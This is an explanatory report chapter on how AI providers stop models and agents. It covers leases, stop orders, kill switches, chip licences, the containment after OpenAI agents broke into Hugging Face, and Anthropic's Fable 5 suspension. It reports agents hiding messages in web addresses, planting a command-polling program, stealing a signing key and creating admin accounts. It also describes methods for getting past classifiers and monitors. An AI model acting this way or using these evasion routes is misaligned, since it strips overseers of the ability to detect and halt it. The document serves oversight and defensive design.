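Intent is hard to judge from a request, because a vaccine researcher and a would-be poisoner may type the same question about a toxin. Anthropic's checks on Fable 5 block or redirect a large share of biology questions that have both peaceful and harmful uses, so Anthropic doesn't recommend the model for professional biology research. More information about the user would help. For example, Anthropic's verification programme lets people who do legitimate cyber defence apply for access that the safeguards on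 its Opus models would otherwise block.

OpenAI's monitors can also use the agent's reasoning and the earlier conversation, which a gateway doesn't have if it receives only the tool call. But OpenAI says a flag from its customer monitoring means only that the actions need review and doesn't establish that anyone broke the rules.

A harmful task can also be split across many requests. Someone who needs 20 pieces of information can ask for them in 20 conversations that each look harmless, so a checker that reads one conversation at a time has nothing to flag. To find the pattern, the provider has to keep the earlier requests and link them to the same person. If the questions come over 60 days and the provider deletes text after 30, it never has all of them at once. If they come from 20 accounts, it also has to discover that the same person controls those accounts. It can't see any questions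 sent to another company.

Using several accounts also helps an attacker who keeps trying. If a checker has an independent 95 percent chance of catching each attempt, 14 attempts give the attacker about an even chance of getting at least one through. Making them all from one account would probably produce a dozen or more alerts, which should be enough for the provider to suspend it. For a similar reason, OpenAI's auto-review stops an agent after repeated denials. If the attacker instead made each attempt from a different account, the provider would see at most one alert per account.

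The checker may also receive content it can't read. If an agent encrypts a file before uploading it, the gateway can read only the destination and the size. It can refuse unreadable files unless the destination is on an approved list, but that would also block some ordinary backups.

Disguised text is harder to refuse because it looks normal. Anthropic's testers got past earlier classifiers by splitting harmful content into innocent-looking pieces or replacing dangerous terms with harmless ones. Using a classifier that reads the question and answer together more than halved the number of successful attacks. Some disguises also impaired the model, cutting its score on an advanced science test from 74 percent to as low as 32 percent. The effect varied, however, and Anthropic expects attackers to find methods that impair the model less.

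Agents can hide messages to each other in web addresses. OpenAI found that some had learned during training to do this on a shared page, for example to exchange answers to test questions. A gateway would log each address in full, but a reviewer would have to recognise the message in it.

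## How is a model that runs on thousands of machines stopped?

To stop a model completely, a provider has to halt every running copy and prevent new ones from starting. It also has to deal with whatever the model's agents have already started, which may be running on other companies' machines. The provider can send a stop order to every copy, or it can give each copy permission to run that expires unless a central service renews it. Expiring permission is slower but more reliable, because it also halts copies that a stop order can't reach.

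### From refusing requests to cutting the power

Suppose an agent that keeps a small firm's accounts starts to misbehave. It has just sent the bank a payment, scheduled a script that emails customers every night, created a second login for itself in the accounting system, and started a program on a server rented from another company. The table lists six ways to stop the agent, roughly in order of how much else each one stops.

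| Stop | What it ends | What it leaves running |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse new requests | The agent's next decision | Replies in progress, tool calls already sent |
| Cut output in progress | Replies that are partly written | Tool calls already sent |
| Revoke the agent's credentials | Its use of tools under those credentials | The model's output, accounts the agent has created |
| End the replicas | All use of the model on those machines | Stored weights, from which new replicas can start |
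| Lock the weights | The start of new replicas | Replicas that have already loaded the weights |
| Cut the power | Everything in the building, including other models | Copies at other sites |

None of these measures recalls the payment. Even cutting the power to the provider's data centre would leave the nightly script, the second login and the rented server in place, because they are elsewhere. Someone would have to find and remove each one separately.

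According to OpenAI, during the break-in at Hugging Face its agents put a small program on Hugging Face's machines that fetched new commands every five seconds. Stopping the model would have ended the supply of commands, but the program would have kept running and checking for more.

Revoking a credential may not work immediately either. Many services check a login token's signature and expiry date but not whether it has been revoked. On 9 July, while the agents were active, Artifactory issued tokens valid for a year. Once agents have stolen the key that signs administrators' tokens, as they did on 13 July, deleting their accounts does little until someone replaces the key.

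Stopping an agent halfway through a job can also do damage. If an agent moves stock records from one database to another by deleting each record from the first and then writing it to the second, stopping it between the two steps loses a record. Tools that complete both steps or neither avoid this.

A full stop combines several of the six, and the order matters. If the provider ends the replicas before it locks the weights, the cluster software may start new ones. The safer order is to refuse requests, lock the weights, set the declared number of replicas to zero, and then end whatever is still running. After a suspected attack, staff should save the memory and logs of the affected machines before shutting them down, because they may need that data to find out what the agents left behind.

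### Stop orders and leases

Suppose a provider with 400 replicas of a model sends a stop order to each one. A network fault has cut three replicas off from the control plane but not from the gateways, so they never receive the order and keep answering customers. The operator gets 397 confirmations and can't tell whether the other three have crashed or are still running. A replica missing from the operator's list won't be sent the order.

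A lease makes stopping the default. It works like this:

1. A replica notes the time and asks a central service for permission to run for 60 seconds.
2. The service checks that nobody has stopped the model and grants the lease.
3. The replica serves requests and asks for a new lease every 20 seconds.
4. If the lease runs out, the engine refuses new requests and aborts those in progress.

The operator stops the model by telling the service to grant no more leases. Every replica that follows the rule halts within 60 seconds, including the three that were cut off and any that nobody had listed.

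The replica has to count the 60 seconds from when it sent its request. If it counted from when the answer arrived, an answer delayed by 10 seconds would let it run 10 seconds longer than the service allows. A slow clock would also let it run longer, but one that runs 1 percent slow adds only 0.6 seconds.

The drawback is that the replicas also halt when the lease service breaks. If the service is down for ten minutes, the first replicas stop after 40 seconds and the last after 60, and the model is unavailable for the remaining nine minutes. At 2,000 requests a second, about 1.1 million requests are refused and up to 20,000 replies are cut off partway.

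A longer lease lets replicas keep running through a longer outage, but it delays every stop. This table assumes 400 replicas that each renew their lease after a third of it has passed, so each has at least two-thirds left when the service fails.

| Length of lease | Renewals per second | Longest wait after a stop | Outage that no customer notices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 seconds | 400 | 3 seconds | 2 seconds |
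| 60 seconds | 20 | 60 seconds | 40 seconds |
| 15 minutes | 1.3 | 15 minutes | 10 minutes |
| 1 hour | 0.3 | 1 hour | 40 minutes |

Lease renewals add little load even when leases are short, so the choice of lease length is mainly a trade-off between stopping the model quickly and tolerating outages of the lease service. Running several copies of the service that agree by consensus would make outages rarer. It also helps if an expired lease halts the engine but leaves the weights in memory, because the replica can then resume as soon as the service returns, without a reload that may take minutes for a large model.

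A provider can use both methods. The stop order halts nearly all replicas within about a second, and the lease limits how long the rest can keep running.

Every stopping method must be outside the model's control, because a model that can alter the lease service, the engine or the list of stopped jobs can keep itself running.

A software lease works only on engines that check for it, so someone who copies the weights can avoid it by loading them into an engine without the check. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed building the check into chips, which would need a valid operating licence to run, according to Axios. The think tank says existing versions of the technology would need hardening against determined attempts to get round it.

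### Where the time goes

Suppose harmful activity begins, a monitor raises an alert, someone decides to stop the model, and the leases run out. Each stage starts when the one before it ends, so in the worst case the total delay is the sum of the longest times:

$$T = t_{\text{detection}} + t_{\text{decision}} + t_{\text{lease}} + t_{\text{abort}}$$

Here $t_{\text{lease}}$ is the time remaining on the newest lease, which is at most the lease's full length, and $t_{\text{abort}}$ is the time the engine takes to drop its current work. If the engine checks the lease between passes, aborting takes a fraction of a second. But if it checks only when a request arrives, a reply in progress can run to its end, which takes almost 11 minutes for a reply of 32,000 tokens at 50 tokens a second.

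Suppose detection takes 15 minutes and staff take the full 30 minutes that OpenAI now allows them to rule out a false alarm. With a 60-second lease, the total is about 46 minutes:

| Case | Detection | Decision | Lease | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 15 min | 30 min | 1 min | 46 min |
| Lease cut to 1 second | 15 min | 30 min | 0 min | 45 min |
| Decision cut to 5 minutes | 15 min | 5 min | 1 min | 21 min |
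| Monitor stops the job itself | 15 min | 0 min | 1 min | 16 min |

The decision takes about two-thirds of the time needed to stop the model, and the lease about 2 percent. Shortening the lease therefore makes little difference to the total, at least until the decision is faster.

OpenAI's record fits this pattern. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) covers the September incident in which staff were unsure whether to end a training run. A switch that takes 35 seconds would account for only 0.4 percent of a 2.5-hour delay. After an alert on 27 June, OpenAI decided to let the evaluation run. Casar (2026), a Democratic congressman, complained to OpenAI that it had let evaluations continue after both that alert and the one on 5 July, although after the second it rebuilt the package server first.

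The formula also assumes that detection happens at all, since a stop that depends on an alert won't happen without one. Axios reports that Anthropic tested its monitoring of Claude Opus 4.6 on 40 simulated attacks, with ten trials of each. Half of the attacks went undetected in all ten trials, and the monitoring caught only 8 every time. Anthropic designed these attacks for the test, so ordinary misbehaviour may be easier to catch.

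One answer is to give long jobs a second lease that only a person can renew. A job that nobody had renewed for eight hours would end even if no monitor had flagged it. With 300 jobs running around the clock and ten minutes for each renewal, the reviews would take 150 hours a day, so the second lease suits only the few jobs that could do the most harm.

### OpenAI's containment, 19 to 29 July 2026

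The containment after the Hugging Face break-in used most of the stops described above. OpenAI's technical report gives the steps:

| Date | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 19–20 July | Stopped the ExploitGym runs in progress and began to disable the evaluation everywhere |
| 20 July, first hours | Ended six pods (groups of running programs) that agents had created, disabled 311 Artifactory repositories used for messages, and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had made |
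| 20 July | Blocked ExploitGym from starting at all, denied research sandboxes all outbound network access at first, and blocked their access to Artifactory |
| By 23 July | Reported all workloads using the research model's family as shut down, and locked the weights |
| 25 July | Stopped all training and inference related to the research model and models derived from it |
| 29 July | Found and shut down another checkpoint from the same family |

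Responders also rebuilt the compromised cluster, its database and its storage, because they couldn't be sure they had found every foothold. On 19 July, agents had created load balancers that may have exposed some internal systems to the internet, and OpenAI added controls to prevent anyone from creating more.

OpenAI cut off the model's network access before it stopped the model. This was a sensible order, since an agent with no network access can do much less harm, and it gave staff time to look for the remaining instances. But it also means the model may have kept running for three to five days after OpenAI connected it to the break-in.

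If all the workloads had ended by 23 July, nothing should have been left to stop on 25 July, so the earlier report probably covered less than its wording suggests. The checkpoint found on 29 July is clearer evidence that the shutdown was incomplete, because it was still in use six days after OpenAI had reported the whole family shut down. A checkpoint is a saved version of a model's weights from some point in its training, and research on one model can produce many of them.

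OpenAI describes the checkpoint as low-traffic, which may explain why nobody noticed it. A search of the request logs for the busiest workloads would rank it near the bottom.

### What to keep in the inventory

To stop every copy, the provider has to know where the copies are. The July containment suggests what an inventory should record:

- every stored copy of the weights, including checkpoints
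- which models derive from which, through further training
- every running replica, the weights it loaded and who can shut it down
- the credentials each agent holds
- the accounts, programs and scheduled jobs that agents have created

Leases reduce the need for some of this. If every engine had needed a lease naming the model's family, refusing to renew those leases would have stopped the forgotten checkpoint along with the others, without anyone having to find it. But the service would have needed a record that this checkpoint belonged to the family, so the second item is necessary even with leases. Leases also don't affect the accounts and programs in the last item.

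An inventory that people fill in will omit any replica they forget to register, so a provider should check it against an independent measurement. GPU memory is a good one to use. A replica that receives one request a day is almost invisible in the traffic, but its weights take up as much memory as those of a busy one. If the invented provider's inventory lists 399 replicas of 8 GPUs each and 3,200 GPUs have weights loaded, 8 GPUs are unaccounted for, and one replica is probably missing from the inventory.

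The same comparison shows whether a stop has worked. Confirmations from the listed replicas only cover the listed replicas.

After the shutdown, OpenAI moved the family's checkpoints to restricted storage, removed the available copies from their original locations and began replacing the keys that protect them. It allows models to run again only case by case, with restrictions and monitoring. It also left ExploitGym disabled. These steps matter because anyone who could still load an old copy could undo the shutdown.

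### Automated shutdown at OpenAI

OpenAI promised two new tools in its August report. One would find and halt evaluations across the company by type of workload, agent or task. The other would end an evaluation if the staff it had paged didn't respond within a short time, which would limit how long the decision stage could last.

The company then told Congress that its engineers were developing "automated shutdown capabilities", according to Reuters' *OpenAI Building 'Automated Shutdown' Capabilities For AI Tools, Letter To Lawmakers Says* (2026). Axios quotes a more ambitious goal of "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". Accounts differ on the letter's date. Casar's reply, dated 2 September, gives it as 31 August.

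Three weeks after the letter, staff still had to end the September training run by hand. On 9 November, OpenAI announced Control Room, whose basic design an earlier chapter described. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Develops AI Kill Switch For Rogue Models* (2026) adds that each job must be registered against an approved safety case, a documented argument that the work is acceptably safe, before it gets an identifier. This gives OpenAI a partial inventory of its jobs, because an unregistered job can't get model output from an engine that enforces the check.

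Because the engines cache permissions, each job in effect runs on a lease of up to 35 seconds. Control Room also fails closed, so, as with any lease, an outage that prevents renewal stops the jobs.

Control Room implements part of the August plan. The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s new kill switch can stop ‘rogue’ AI models in 35 seconds* reports that OpenAI has connected Control Room to the monitors, and that the system may stop a job itself, depending on the details and severity of the problem. That would nearly eliminate the decision stage in the cases it covers. OpenAI hasn't said publicly which cases those are, so it is hard to judge how close this comes to "fully autonomous".

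Control Room stops jobs. To stop a whole family of models with it, as the July containment required, staff would need a list of every job using the family or a way to refuse all those jobs at once. Control Room also covers research, and OpenAI has given no comparable time for taking down a model that serves customers.

### When should software stop a job without asking?

Automation saves the decision time but turns every false alarm into an interruption. Let $p$ be the chance that an alert is real, $h$ the harm that an immediate pause would prevent, and $c$ the cost of a needless pause. Pausing at once is worthwhile on average if

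$$p\,h > (1-p)\,c$$

In the previous chapter's example, the checker raised about 1,000 false alerts and 9.5 real ones a day. For pausing on every alert to be worthwhile on average, a justified pause would have to prevent about 105 times as much harm as a needless one causes. With a second checker, about 10 false alerts and 9 real ones remain, and the ratio falls to 1.1.

Automatic pauses therefore depend more on accurate alerts than on fast switches. They also work better where a pause does little harm. Pausing a training run wastes some GPU time, but pausing an agent in a hospital's booking system leaves patients waiting. It seems reasonable to let monitors pause research jobs freely and to require much stronger evidence before they cut off customers.

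Making the pause reversible lowers $c$ further. If the engine can freeze a job and later continue it from the same point, a false alarm only delays the job by the minutes it takes someone to release it. A frozen job can still fail if a tool times out waiting for it.

### MuleSoft's Agent Kill Switch

Companies that only use other firms' models can buy a tool to stop their own agents. MuleSoft, owned by Salesforce, sells one called Agent Kill Switch as part of its gateway. MuleSoft claims that an operator can stop a single request, a session, one agent or a whole company account without disturbing healthy agents. It also claims that the stop blocks every model proxy (a gateway in front of a model) at the same time, and that one click restores the agent to its exact previous state.

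MuleSoft argues that operators hesitate when a signal is ambiguous, and that a reversible stop makes it rational to act early. This is the argument about $c$ above, and it is a good one, but restoring an agent doesn't unsend an email it sent before the stop.

MuleSoft's documentation page *Detect and Contain Rogue Agents* describes a more limited feature than the product's marketing does. The feature works only on gateways that the customer runs itself. The customer has to apply the policy to each model proxy separately, so an agent can still use any proxy the customer missed. The policy also blocks an agent only when its registered identity matches exactly, so an agent that obtained credentials under another identity would presumably get through.

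A person has to review a flagged agent before it goes into quarantine. In MuleSoft's own example, an agent goes wrong on a Saturday afternoon. The switch may well work in seconds, but someone has to return to work after the weekend to press it. MuleSoft cites no tests of the product against an agent that tries to evade it.

### Claude Fable 5's suspension

In June 2026, Anthropic had to withdraw two models from all their users three days after launch. The US Commerce Department had used export controls to bar it from giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, including its own foreign employees, as Fortune (2026) reports. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards. (A later chapter covers the powers behind such orders.)

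The order applied only to foreign nationals, but it took effect immediately. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. If a gateway can't tell which users belong to a group, it has to refuse all users to be sure of refusing that group.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) gives the time the directive arrived. Willison (2026), a programmer, ran a script that sent the model a short greeting about once a minute until it stopped answering. IsDown preserves the notices to customers from Anthropic (*We’ve suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5*, 2026) and AWS (*Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access*, 2026).

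| 12 June, US Eastern time | Event |
|---|---|
| 5:21 pm | The directive reaches Anthropic |
| 8:50 pm | Anthropic's status page announces that it has suspended access |
| 9:01 pm | Willison can still use Fable 5 in Anthropic's app and in Claude Code |
| 9:26 pm | AWS announces that Anthropic has asked it to revoke access in all regions |
| 9:57 pm | Fable 5 answers Willison's script for the last time |
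| 9:59 pm | The API returns an error that recommends Opus 4.8 |

(The AWS time assumes that the copy of its notice uses UTC, as IsDown (2026) does for Anthropic's.)

The whole process took 4 hours and 38 minutes for Willison's account. That is a poor measure of how fast Anthropic can switch off a model, because the company also had to read the order, decide what it required and write to its customers. The gap between the notice and the model's last reply, which was more than an hour, is more informative. Anthropic may have withdrawn access in stages or sent the notice early, but either way, a provider's announcement doesn't establish that a model has stopped. Willison's script was a better test, and anyone with an account could have run it.

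AWS had to carry out part of the stop, which is consistent with the count of control points in an earlier chapter. The government allowed some US organisations to use Mythos 5 again from 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days. Fable 5 came back on Anthropic's own platform on 1 July, but customers of AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft had to wait for Anthropic to re-enable it on those platforms.

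The order left all of Anthropic's other models available. Anthropic must have kept the weights of Fable 5, since the model returned, and it probably ran the model internally to test the new classifier it trained during the suspension. That classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases, but it also raises more false alarms in ordinary programming work.

The software company Cosmic also kept its Fable 5 agents running. According to its *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back*, it automatically moved all of them to Opus 4.8 with "zero downtime", and customers didn't have to change anything.

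This was a good outcome for an export order, because the government had restricted a model and the customers' work could continue without it. In a safety stop, automatic fallback to another model could defeat the purpose. An agent's software sends the whole conversation with every request, so the replacement model would receive the same goal, the same half-finished plan and any planted instruction that misled the first model. It would also have the same tools and credentials. To stop an agent, an operator has to block the agent's identity, whichever model it uses, and switch off automatic fallback.

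## What keeps running outside the provider's reach?

A provider can't directly stop copies of its model that run on other people's machines, because requests to those copies don't pass through the provider's gateway. The operator may be a partner cloud, a government department, a thief, or someone who has downloaded open weights (model parameters published for anyone to run).

| Where the copy runs | Who can stop it | What the developer can do |
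|---|---|---|
| Partner cloud | The partner | Ask it to act, under their contract |
| Closed government or company network | The customer, or the contractor that runs the network | Withhold later versions, sue over misuse |
| Anywhere, from open weights | Whoever runs the copy, or owns the machines | Remove the download, which leaves existing copies |
| A thief's machines | The thief, the company renting out the machines, or the police | Report the theft and help to find the copy |

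### Copies that partners and customers run

A partner cloud can stop a model when the developer asks, as AWS did with Fable 5 in June 2026. How fast it must act depends on the contract.

A developer has less influence over a copy of its model on a closed network, as a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon showed. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic refused to drop its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In early 2026 the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk. In a memo, an official argued that Anthropic might disable the model or change its behaviour during a military operation.

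In August, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) found that Anthropic can't "access, alter, or shut down" its model after the model has been supplied to the department or a contractor and deployed. Anthropic also can't read the department's prompts. A safeguard in the government version gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic can't see the scores and the safeguard can't block anything. The bans on certain uses were purely contractual, and Anthropic had no technical means to enforce them.

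Anthropic had an obvious interest in this finding. Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company told an appeals court in April that it had no "kill switch". But the government produced no contrary evidence and backed away from its claim, so the finding seems reliable for these deployments.

Anthropic also can't repair a deployed model remotely. It would have to train a replacement, which the department and its cloud providers would test before approving.

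The customer can act much faster. On 27 February, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. The General Services Administration announced the same day that it was suspending Anthropic's models on its shared AI service, and the government's personnel office blocked access to Claude. The Treasury had removed the models by the end of the following week, while the Pentagon gave itself 180 days to do so.

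A developer could supply such customers with a model that needs a lease to run, like the replicas in the previous chapter. On a network with no outside connection, someone would have to carry in each signed renewal. But the Pentagon treated the possibility of a remote shutdown as a threat, so it would be unlikely to accept such a model.

### Open and stolen weights

The developer of an open model can take down its download page, but everyone who has the file can keep using the model. A cloud company can shut down a copy on machines it rents out, if it knows the copy is there. A model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each, fits on thirteen 80 GB GPUs, which is a small order for a large cloud company.

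Later models of similar ability may not need a data centre. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that models small enough for consumer GPUs match the best models' performance within a year. Stopping a copy could then require finding a computer in someone's home.

The safeguards in open models are easy to bypass because nobody controls access, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. Whoever runs a copy of the model can leave out the gateway, the classifiers and the logs.

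Defenders also benefit from a model that no provider can withdraw. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open Chinese model, to help defend itself against OpenAI's agents. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* that a system that stops one attack can then fend off millions more. Papadatos, a critic in the same article, calls this overstated because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can.

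A stolen model is easier to contain at first, because there may be only one copy. Egress limits can slow the theft, and encryption can make the stolen file useless without the key. But once the thief has working weights, the developer has no contractual control over them. If the thief is a foreign government, the police may not be able to help either. If the thief posts the weights online, they are open weights in practice.

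### How long a stop removes a capability

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open models had lagged the best closed ones by four months on average since January. The average gap was 8 points on its capability index, similar to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

Suppose open models match a capability $g$ months after a closed model first has it, and someone stops the closed model $a$ months after its release. The stop then keeps the capability out of open weights for

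$$\max(0,\ g-a)\ \text{months}$$

| Gap | Stop after 3 days | Stop after 2 months | Stop after 5 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 3.9 months | 2 months | None |
| 7 months | 6.9 months | 5 months | 2 months |
| 8 months | 7.9 months | 6 months | 3 months |

The longer gaps are plausible for some capabilities. In October 2026, Epoch AI put the lag in cyber skills at six to seven months. *How far behind are open models* compares public and private benchmarks and suggests that the gap is almost twice as large as the public ones show, so a four-month gap would really be nearly eight. But some companies that host open models run them badly, which may make the gap look larger in private tests.

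AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found that GLM-5.2, an open model released in June 2026, matched Claude Opus 4.5 from November 2025 in long exercises on simulated networks. If someone had stopped Opus 4.5 in December 2025, open models would have taken about six more months to reach that level. By July 2026, stopping it would have been too late because GLM-5.2 had already reached that level.

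That time may still be valuable. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at cyber tasks than the strongest closed US models. But a less capable model can still be dangerous. According to Epoch AI, GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users had received the updates, for about $1,000 per attack.

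The formula also leaves out other closed models. Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 came out between 19 February and 23 April 2026, and their scores on Epoch AI's index are within about two points of each other. Stopping any one of them would have left three close substitutes from at least two companies. Stopping a model removes a capability from the world only if that model is clearly ahead of all the others, or if the other providers stop theirs too.

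### When traffic moves to another model

Many companies' gateways can switch to a substitute automatically when a model fails. A typical gateway has a list of models in order of preference and works like this:

1. It sends the request to the first model on the list.
2. If it gets an error, or no reply within a set time, it converts the conversation to the second provider's format and sends it there.
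3. After several failures in a row, it skips the first model for a minute or so.
4. It then tries the first model again, and moves traffic back if the model answers.

A safety stop and a broken data centre may both produce errors, and the gateway handles them the same way. The provider could return a special error for a safety stop, but the customer decides what the gateway does with it.

Failover can also overload other providers. Suppose three equal providers each use 70 percent of their capacity. If one stops and its traffic splits evenly between the other two, each needs 105 percent of its capacity. They then have to refuse some requests, including requests from customers who never used the stopped model.

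Failover helps when the model itself is the problem, for example because it sabotages code. It helped Cosmic's customers when Anthropic suspended Fable 5. Failover also reduces the harm from a false alarm, so the provider can justify stopping the model on weaker evidence.

If the activity itself is the problem, failover makes it harder to stop. Suppose a criminal's agents send fraudulent emails through five providers. If each provider has an independent 90 percent chance of finding and stopping the campaign, the chance that all five do is 59 percent ($0.9^5$). The criminal can also run an open model on private machines as a last fallback, which no provider can switch off.

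| Target of the stop | Effect of failover | Better place to act |
|---|---|---|
| A faulty model | Work continues without it | Every engine that runs the model |
| An agent with a harmful plan | The plan continues on another model | The agent's identity and its tool credentials |
| A customer's criminal campaign | The campaign moves to another provider | The services it needs, such as email and payments |

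The last two places work because the activity must pass through them whichever model it uses, but they require cooperation from companies that may have no contract with the provider.

Some customers can't switch so easily. After the Pentagon cancelled its contract with Anthropic, OpenAI agreed to supply the military, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic seeks to debunk Pentagon's claims about its control over AI technology*. But ASIS International's *Anthropic Refusal* reports that removing Claude would probably take at least three months. Operators would have to change the data they feed into the models, rethink how they share it with intelligence agencies, and check that the replacements worked as expected. Suddenly cutting off a customer like this is a much more serious decision because it could halt important work for months.

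### An operating licence for chips

All these copies need chips, so some researchers want to put the chokepoint there. *Secure, Governable Chips*, a 2024 report by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), proposed the operating licence mentioned in the previous chapter. Under this licence, a chip would work only while it holds a valid signed authorisation.

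A licence of this kind could work as follows:

1. **Manufacture.** The maker gives each chip a unique identity and stores the licensing authority's public key in it. This key can check the authority's signatures but can't create them.
2. **Issue.** The authority decides whether the owner may use the chip. If so, it signs a licence with the chip's identity, a serial number and an expiry time.
3. **Check.** The chip verifies the signature, confirms that the identity is its own, and rejects any serial number lower than the last one it accepted, so the owner can't reuse an old licence.
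4. **Expiry.** When the licence runs out, the chip stops doing useful calculations, or slows down so much that it can't run a large model.
5. **Renewal.** The owner requests a new licence before the old one expires, and the authority can refuse.

The expiry time needs a clock that the owner can't turn back. The licence could instead allow a fixed number of running hours, which the chip counts itself. The chip doesn't need an internet connection, since someone can carry the licence in on a disk.

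Renewing licences puts little load on the authority. If a million chips have 30-day licences and renew them every 10 days, it handles just over one request a second. The chips can keep working through a 20-day outage of the authority. But a chip that renewed just before the authority ordered a stop could run for another 30 days, which is far too slow for an emergency. Daily licences would cut the wait to a day, but they would have the same drawback as short leases on replicas.

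The licence also applies to a chip, not to a model. To stop one model, the authority has to know which chips run it, and refusing to renew their licences stops everything else running on them. If an open model runs on unknown machines, the authority could only refuse to renew every licence whose use it can't check.

The *FlexHEG Interim Report 2024* (2024) describes chips that could enforce more specific rules, such as a limit on the size of a training run or the amount of data it uses. Those rules are more useful for controlling training than for stopping a model that people already have.

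### What engineers and legislators have done

Parts of the technology exist. Nvidia's AI chips contain secure cryptographic modules, according to an article that CNAS reproduces in part. In November 2023, the Future of Life Institute and the start-up Mithril Security used the security module of an Intel processor to restrict who could use an AI model. They demonstrated this on one processor and did not build a licence system for a data centre.

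Engineers have also demonstrated a way to verify a chip's location on Nvidia's H100, as Dorsey (2026), in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, describes. The method relies on delay. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it and sends it back, and the server measures the time $t$ for the round trip. No signal travels faster than light, whose speed is $c$, so the distance $d$ between them is at most

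$$d \le \frac{ct}{2}$$

A reply within 10 milliseconds shows that the chip is no more than 1,500 km from the server. A slow network can make the chip seem farther away but never closer. The owner could cheat only by extracting the chip's secret key and using it on a machine nearer the server.

US legislators have concentrated on the location of chips. The Chip Security Act is meant to detect exported chips that smugglers divert to places such as China. A House committee approved it by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026 (FastDemocracy, *Chip Security Act*, 2025). The committee's text, as quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported chips. That mechanism can be software, firmware, hardware or periodic inspections of the building that houses the chips. Rehman, who says she has no legal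 background, points out that an owner who knows when inspectors are coming can move the evidence.

By early December 2026, the bill's supporters had cleared the way to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. That makes it likely to become law, according to Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. But the Act would help the government find a chip, and wouldn't give it the power to switch one off. (The next chapter covers the laws on stopping models.)

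### The dispute over kill switches

Nvidia rejects built-in kill switches altogether. Its chief security officer, David Reber Jr., set out its objections in August 2025, after China's internet regulator summoned the company to explain whether its H20 chips had backdoors, according to PC Gamer's *There is no such thing as a good secret backdoor says Nvidia*.

Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* mainly argues that a kill switch is a single point of failure and "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". Good security uses several layers so that one flaw can't shut down a system, and adding a kill switch deliberately creates such a flaw. The piece also points out that Nvidia's GPUs are used in CT scanners and air-traffic radar systems.

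Reber's historical example is the Clipper Chip of 1993, an encryption chip with built-in access for the US government. Researchers found serious flaws in it, and it made users trust their systems less. Reber accepts tools such as remote wiping on phones, because the user chooses and controls them, but argues that nobody should build such a control permanently into hardware.

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* replies that the bill's supporters don't want kill switches either. It quotes a clause from an earlier version of the bill that bars reading the Act as requiring a kill switch or a mechanism that disables chips outside a set area. CNAS argued in December 2024 that hardware controls can be good or bad depending on their design. It cited Apple's Secure Enclave as a good example, a module in iPhones that allows only genuine system software to run and helps deter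 theft.

Nvidia may also take a softer position on tracking in private. According to Newsroom America, MIT Technology Review reported that the company had told Bill Foster, a congressman behind the bill, that the bill's tracking requirements were technically feasible.

The Action Fund's reply is convincing for location checks, but it doesn't apply to an operating licence, which is a kill switch by design. Supporters of a licence can answer Reber's complaint about secret backdoors, since the licence would be public knowledge. They could also limit it to data-centre chips and exempt hospitals. Reber's argument about single points of failure is harder to answer, because whoever controlled the licensing authority could disable every chip that depends on it.

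A former congressman adds a commercial objection in Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026). He recalls voting in 1998 to put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers responded by selling satellites with no American parts. He fears the same will happen with chips, and notes that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier. A US licence would not affect any of those chips. According to Axios, CNAS itself suggests that countries with access to advanced chips would have to coordinate so that all such chips have the mechanism.

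### Tampering, old chips and the signing key

A chip's owner has physical access to it and can attack it for as long as necessary. CNAS distinguishes minimally, covertly and openly adversarial settings. Tamper-evident seals combined with inspections may deter an owner who would cheat only in secret. They won't deter one who cheats openly, such as a government that has seized the chips, so the chip itself has to resist the attack. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) lists protection against such well-resourced attackers as an unsolved problem.

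The type of attack matters as well. Suppose a technician needs two days to physically disable the check on one chip. Unlocking the invented provider's 3,200 GPUs would take about 25 years of work, but unlocking the 13 needed for one copy of a trillion-parameter model would take 26 days. A licence that is slow to break could therefore restrain a large service but fail to stop a single copy. If the flaw is in the firmware, the attacker can write one program that unlocks every chip. One defence is to spread thousands of separate checks across the chip, so that the attacker has to defeat them all.

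Chips already in use are a larger gap. CNAS suggested that firmware updates could add an early version of the on-chip licence to exported chips, as a condition of the export licence. An owner who already has the chips has little reason to install such an update. If all new chips carried the check from today, the world's total computing power doubled every year and no old chips wore out, the old chips would provide only an eighth of the total after three years. That would still be as much computing power as the whole world has today, which is plenty to run today's models.

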